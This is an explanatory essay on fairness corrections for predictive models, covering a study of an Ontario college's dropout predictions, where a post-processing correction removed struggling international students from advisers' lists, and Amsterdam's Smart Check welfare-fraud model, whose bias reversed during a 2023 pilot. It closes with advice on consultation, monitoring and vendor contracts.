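*Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (Madaio et al., 2022) studied how 33 practitioners in ten teams at three technology companies planned to compare their systems' performance across groups. The teams struggled to choose performance measures, decide which groups were most relevant and find data on them. They had little contact with the people their systems would affect, and business priorities favoured customers over marginalised groups. Balayn and colleagues (2023) asked 30 practitioners to build a model and found that fairness software had both good and bad effects on how they worked.

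Two older studies cited by McConvey and colleagues describe similar constraints. Holstein and colleagues (2019) found that industry practitioners often could not access the data and models they were supposed to make fair. Veale and colleagues found that public-sector teams work under institutional limits that fairness research rarely considers.

At the Ontario college that McConvey and colleagues studied, for example, the available data limited which groups the researchers could compare. The college's records included whether students were the first in their family to attend college, which many colleges use as a sign of disadvantage, but only 47% of students had reported it. Its data on how students paid their fees showed little more than whether they were domestic or international. The researchers therefore compared groups by age, gender and residency, and any disparity affecting first-generation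 students went unmeasured. The "unknown gender" category combined non-binary students with those who had declined to answer and those whose data was missing. It had 154 members among 168,550 records.

### A correction that went to the wrong students

The college wants to find new students who are likely to drop out, so that advisers can contact them. In the study, a positive prediction is that a student will succeed. A false positive is a struggling student whom no adviser contacts, and a false negative is a successful student who takes up an adviser's time.

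One of the six corrections, bias mitigation post-processing, finds people whose prediction would change if they belonged to a different group, then changes some predictions in favour of the disadvantaged group. The original method finds these people by querying the model. A vendor's contract would prevent that, so the researchers trained a stand-in model on the college's own data. Their code treated the smaller group as the disadvantaged one. For residency, this was international students, who were 42% of the total.

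| | Domestic | International |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted to succeed, before | 75.6% | 91.6% |
| Predicted to succeed, after | 75.6% | 95.6% |
| Struggling students missed, before | 43.8% | 56.3% |
| Struggling students missed, after | 43.8% | 77.3% |

The method changed 706 predictions among 42,138 test records, all for international students. The result was the same with each of 20 random seeds. The published rates imply that about 580 of the 706 were struggling students and that the correction took nearly half of the flagged international students off the advisers' list.

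McConvey and colleagues call international students the group that was already advantaged, because the model predicted success for more of them. They add that neither a group's size nor its positive rate shows who is really disadvantaged. By the error that matters most to a struggling student, international students were worse off from the start, since the model missed 56% of those who needed help, compared with 44% of domestic students. On that view, the code happened to favour the right group, but in the wrong way, by predicting success for more of its students. A positive prediction helps a loan applicant, but here it could mean that a student was offered no help.

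Reject option classification had a milder version of the same problem, because the researchers' code for it also identified the disadvantaged group by its size. When they changed the code to favour whichever group had the lower positive rate, the method narrowed the residency gap from 16.1 percentage points to 8.6, but the share of struggling domestic students it missed rose from 43.8% to 49.9%. The same change left bias mitigation with no effect, because other parts of the code treated a group as disadvantaged only if it was a minority.

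For age and gender, the smallest group also had the lowest positive rate, so the rule about size looked harmless. A college that tested the code only on those two attributes would not have noticed the problem.

Two other methods each improved one measure, but with side effects an adviser would notice at once. One brought the true positive rates for women and men close together by predicting success for almost everybody, which raised the share of struggling women it missed from 56% to 84%. The other aimed for a positive rate of 50% in every group, which would flag half of all new students, or about 100 per adviser at a college with 3,000 new students and 15 advisers. McConvey and colleagues call a correction "fairness theatre" when it brings the figures on a dashboard closer together but the errors that affect people stay the same or get worse.

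The researchers tested their own versions of the six methods on a model they had built, so the study's exact error rates may not apply to any vendor's product. The mistake about group size was in their code. A user of IBM's software would have had to name the unprivileged group, and could have been asked to justify the choice. But a college that bought a ready-made correction might never learn that the choice existed.

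### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to decide which welfare applications to investigate for errors or fraud. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit people's homes, and more than half of their investigations of applications find nothing wrong. The city wanted to investigate fewer applications and choose them more accurately. It also wanted to avoid repeating a national scandal in which the authorities had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefits fraud. Most of those parents were migrants or migrants' children.

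The model scored each application on 15 features and flagged those that scored above 0.56. The features did not include gender, nationality or age. The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, so it could learn any prejudice in how caseworkers had chosen and judged those cases. More than half of these records were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people.

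The model flags people for investigation, so a false positive is a person it flags wrongly. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that obtained the model and had the city run tests on its data, published these figures for the model's first version.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did nothing wrong | 25.9% | 43.9% |
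| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the last suggests bias against Dutch ones. The city chose the second row, the "false positive share", because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This measure is also more practical because the city can calculate it by investigating only the people the model flags, while the third row also requires knowing how many unflagged people did nothing wrong.

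But the false positive share depends on base rates. These figures imply that 53% of the Dutch applicants and 40% of the non-Dutch ones had done nothing wrong. If the city equalised the false positive share and those proportions didn't change, an innocent non-Dutch applicant would still be 1.3 times as likely to be investigated as an innocent Dutch one.

The city tried the model on applications from 2021 and 2022, and investigators checked the flagged ones without any consequences for the applicants. It then reweighted the training records. Among cases worth investigating, it gave more weight to applicants with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western nationality, and it did the reverse among the other cases. Reweighting is pre-processing, not a post-hoc correction. Separate thresholds by nationality would have required the city to use nationality in each decision, which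 it had deliberately avoided.

The next table shows who was more likely to be wrongly flagged at each stage. It combines Lighthouse Reports' analysis with the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

| | Groups wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Women and Dutch nationals |
| First model | Men (by 14%), non-Dutch nationals (by 30%) and people with a non-Western nationality (almost twice as often) |
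| Reweighted model, before the pilot | Men, about as much as before. The gap by nationality had almost gone |
| Reweighted model, live pilot | Women (by 22%), Dutch nationals and parents |

The City of Amsterdam stated in its public algorithm register that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. That matched the tests run before the pilot. In the pilot, from June to August 2023, the city used the model on nearly 1,600 live applications, and the bias reappeared in the opposite direction.

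Nobody has fully explained the reversal. A threshold that was too low explains why so many people were flagged, but not why the group flagged more often changed. The applicants may have differed from those in the earlier tests, and chance may also have played a part. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged a tenth of all applicants, a 22% difference between women and men would be about 2 percentage points, with a margin of error of 3 points.

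The model also flagged more people than caseworkers did and was hardly better at its main job, finding applications that deserved a closer look. The project team asked for about another year to improve it, but in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later explained that a system with so much bias would have been very hard to justify. The city had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants.

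### Involving the people affected

Starting in autumn 2021, Amsterdam consulted a Participation Council of 15 welfare recipients and advocates. Their comments led the city to use fewer features and to drop age. In March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment should end, because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent and screening everybody was disproportionate, but the city continued. It had asked for advice on how to build the model and had no procedure for handling a recommendation to abandon it.

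McConvey and colleagues recommend giving student boards authority over fairness criteria, rather than only consulting them. Their results suggest that a good first question for such a board is whether a place on an adviser's list helps or stigmatises international students. Those students could have told the college, which needed to know before its code could correct anything in their favour.

Consultation will not produce a complete list of groups. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that reweighting by nationality could leave women with a migration background worse off, and that correcting for this could still leave migrant women in certain postcodes worse off. This problem, which is Theorem 2 in practice, is a good reason to keep looking for harm after launch. It applies equally to human caseworkers, whose decisions also have a worst split of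 people into groups.

### Watching groups that are not on the list

Amsterdam never checked whether its model treated parents differently. Lighthouse Reports did, and found that innocent full-time parents were more likely than others to be wrongly flagged. Reweighting by nationality had widened this gap.

Privacy law prevented the city from handing over individual records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and returned only totals. These covered eight characteristics, three sets of data, and the model before and after reweighting. The journalists had to trust the city's results, and the city could not reproduce all of its own earlier figures. Still, the arrangement let outsiders test a group that the city had not thought of, and other organisations could copy it without publishing anyone's data.

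An organisation that finds such a group can compute a new correction if it has kept the original score. Amsterdam had built its fairness adjustment into the training data, so adding parents to the adjustment would have meant choosing new weights and retraining the model. A college that buys predictions should therefore store the vendor's scores alongside its own adjusted decisions.

### Setting a date for the next decision

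Populations, laws and records change, so a list that was reasonable at launch may not remain so. Amsterdam's pilot worked well as a safeguard against this because it was short, the city had said beforehand that it would judge the model on bias and accuracy, and an official with the power to stop the pilot did so when the model failed on both.

Organisations that buy a model from a vendor have to secure the same power in the contract. McConvey and colleagues suggest regular audits shared with student representatives, remedies when a disparity exceeds an agreed limit, and a right to have the model retrained when circumstances change. They acknowledge that many colleges lack the expertise to write such terms, that a few large vendors dominate the market, and that audit rights often achieve little when the vendor does not cooperate. They also recommend planning fairness and staffing together,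 since a correction will not help students if it flags more of them than advisers can see.

A review also needs something to compare the model with. Amsterdam measured the errors of its own caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found that they too were biased, against women and Dutch nationals. When the pilot ended, those caseworkers took over again. The city promised a report on bias in their decisions but, as of June 2025, had postponed it several times.
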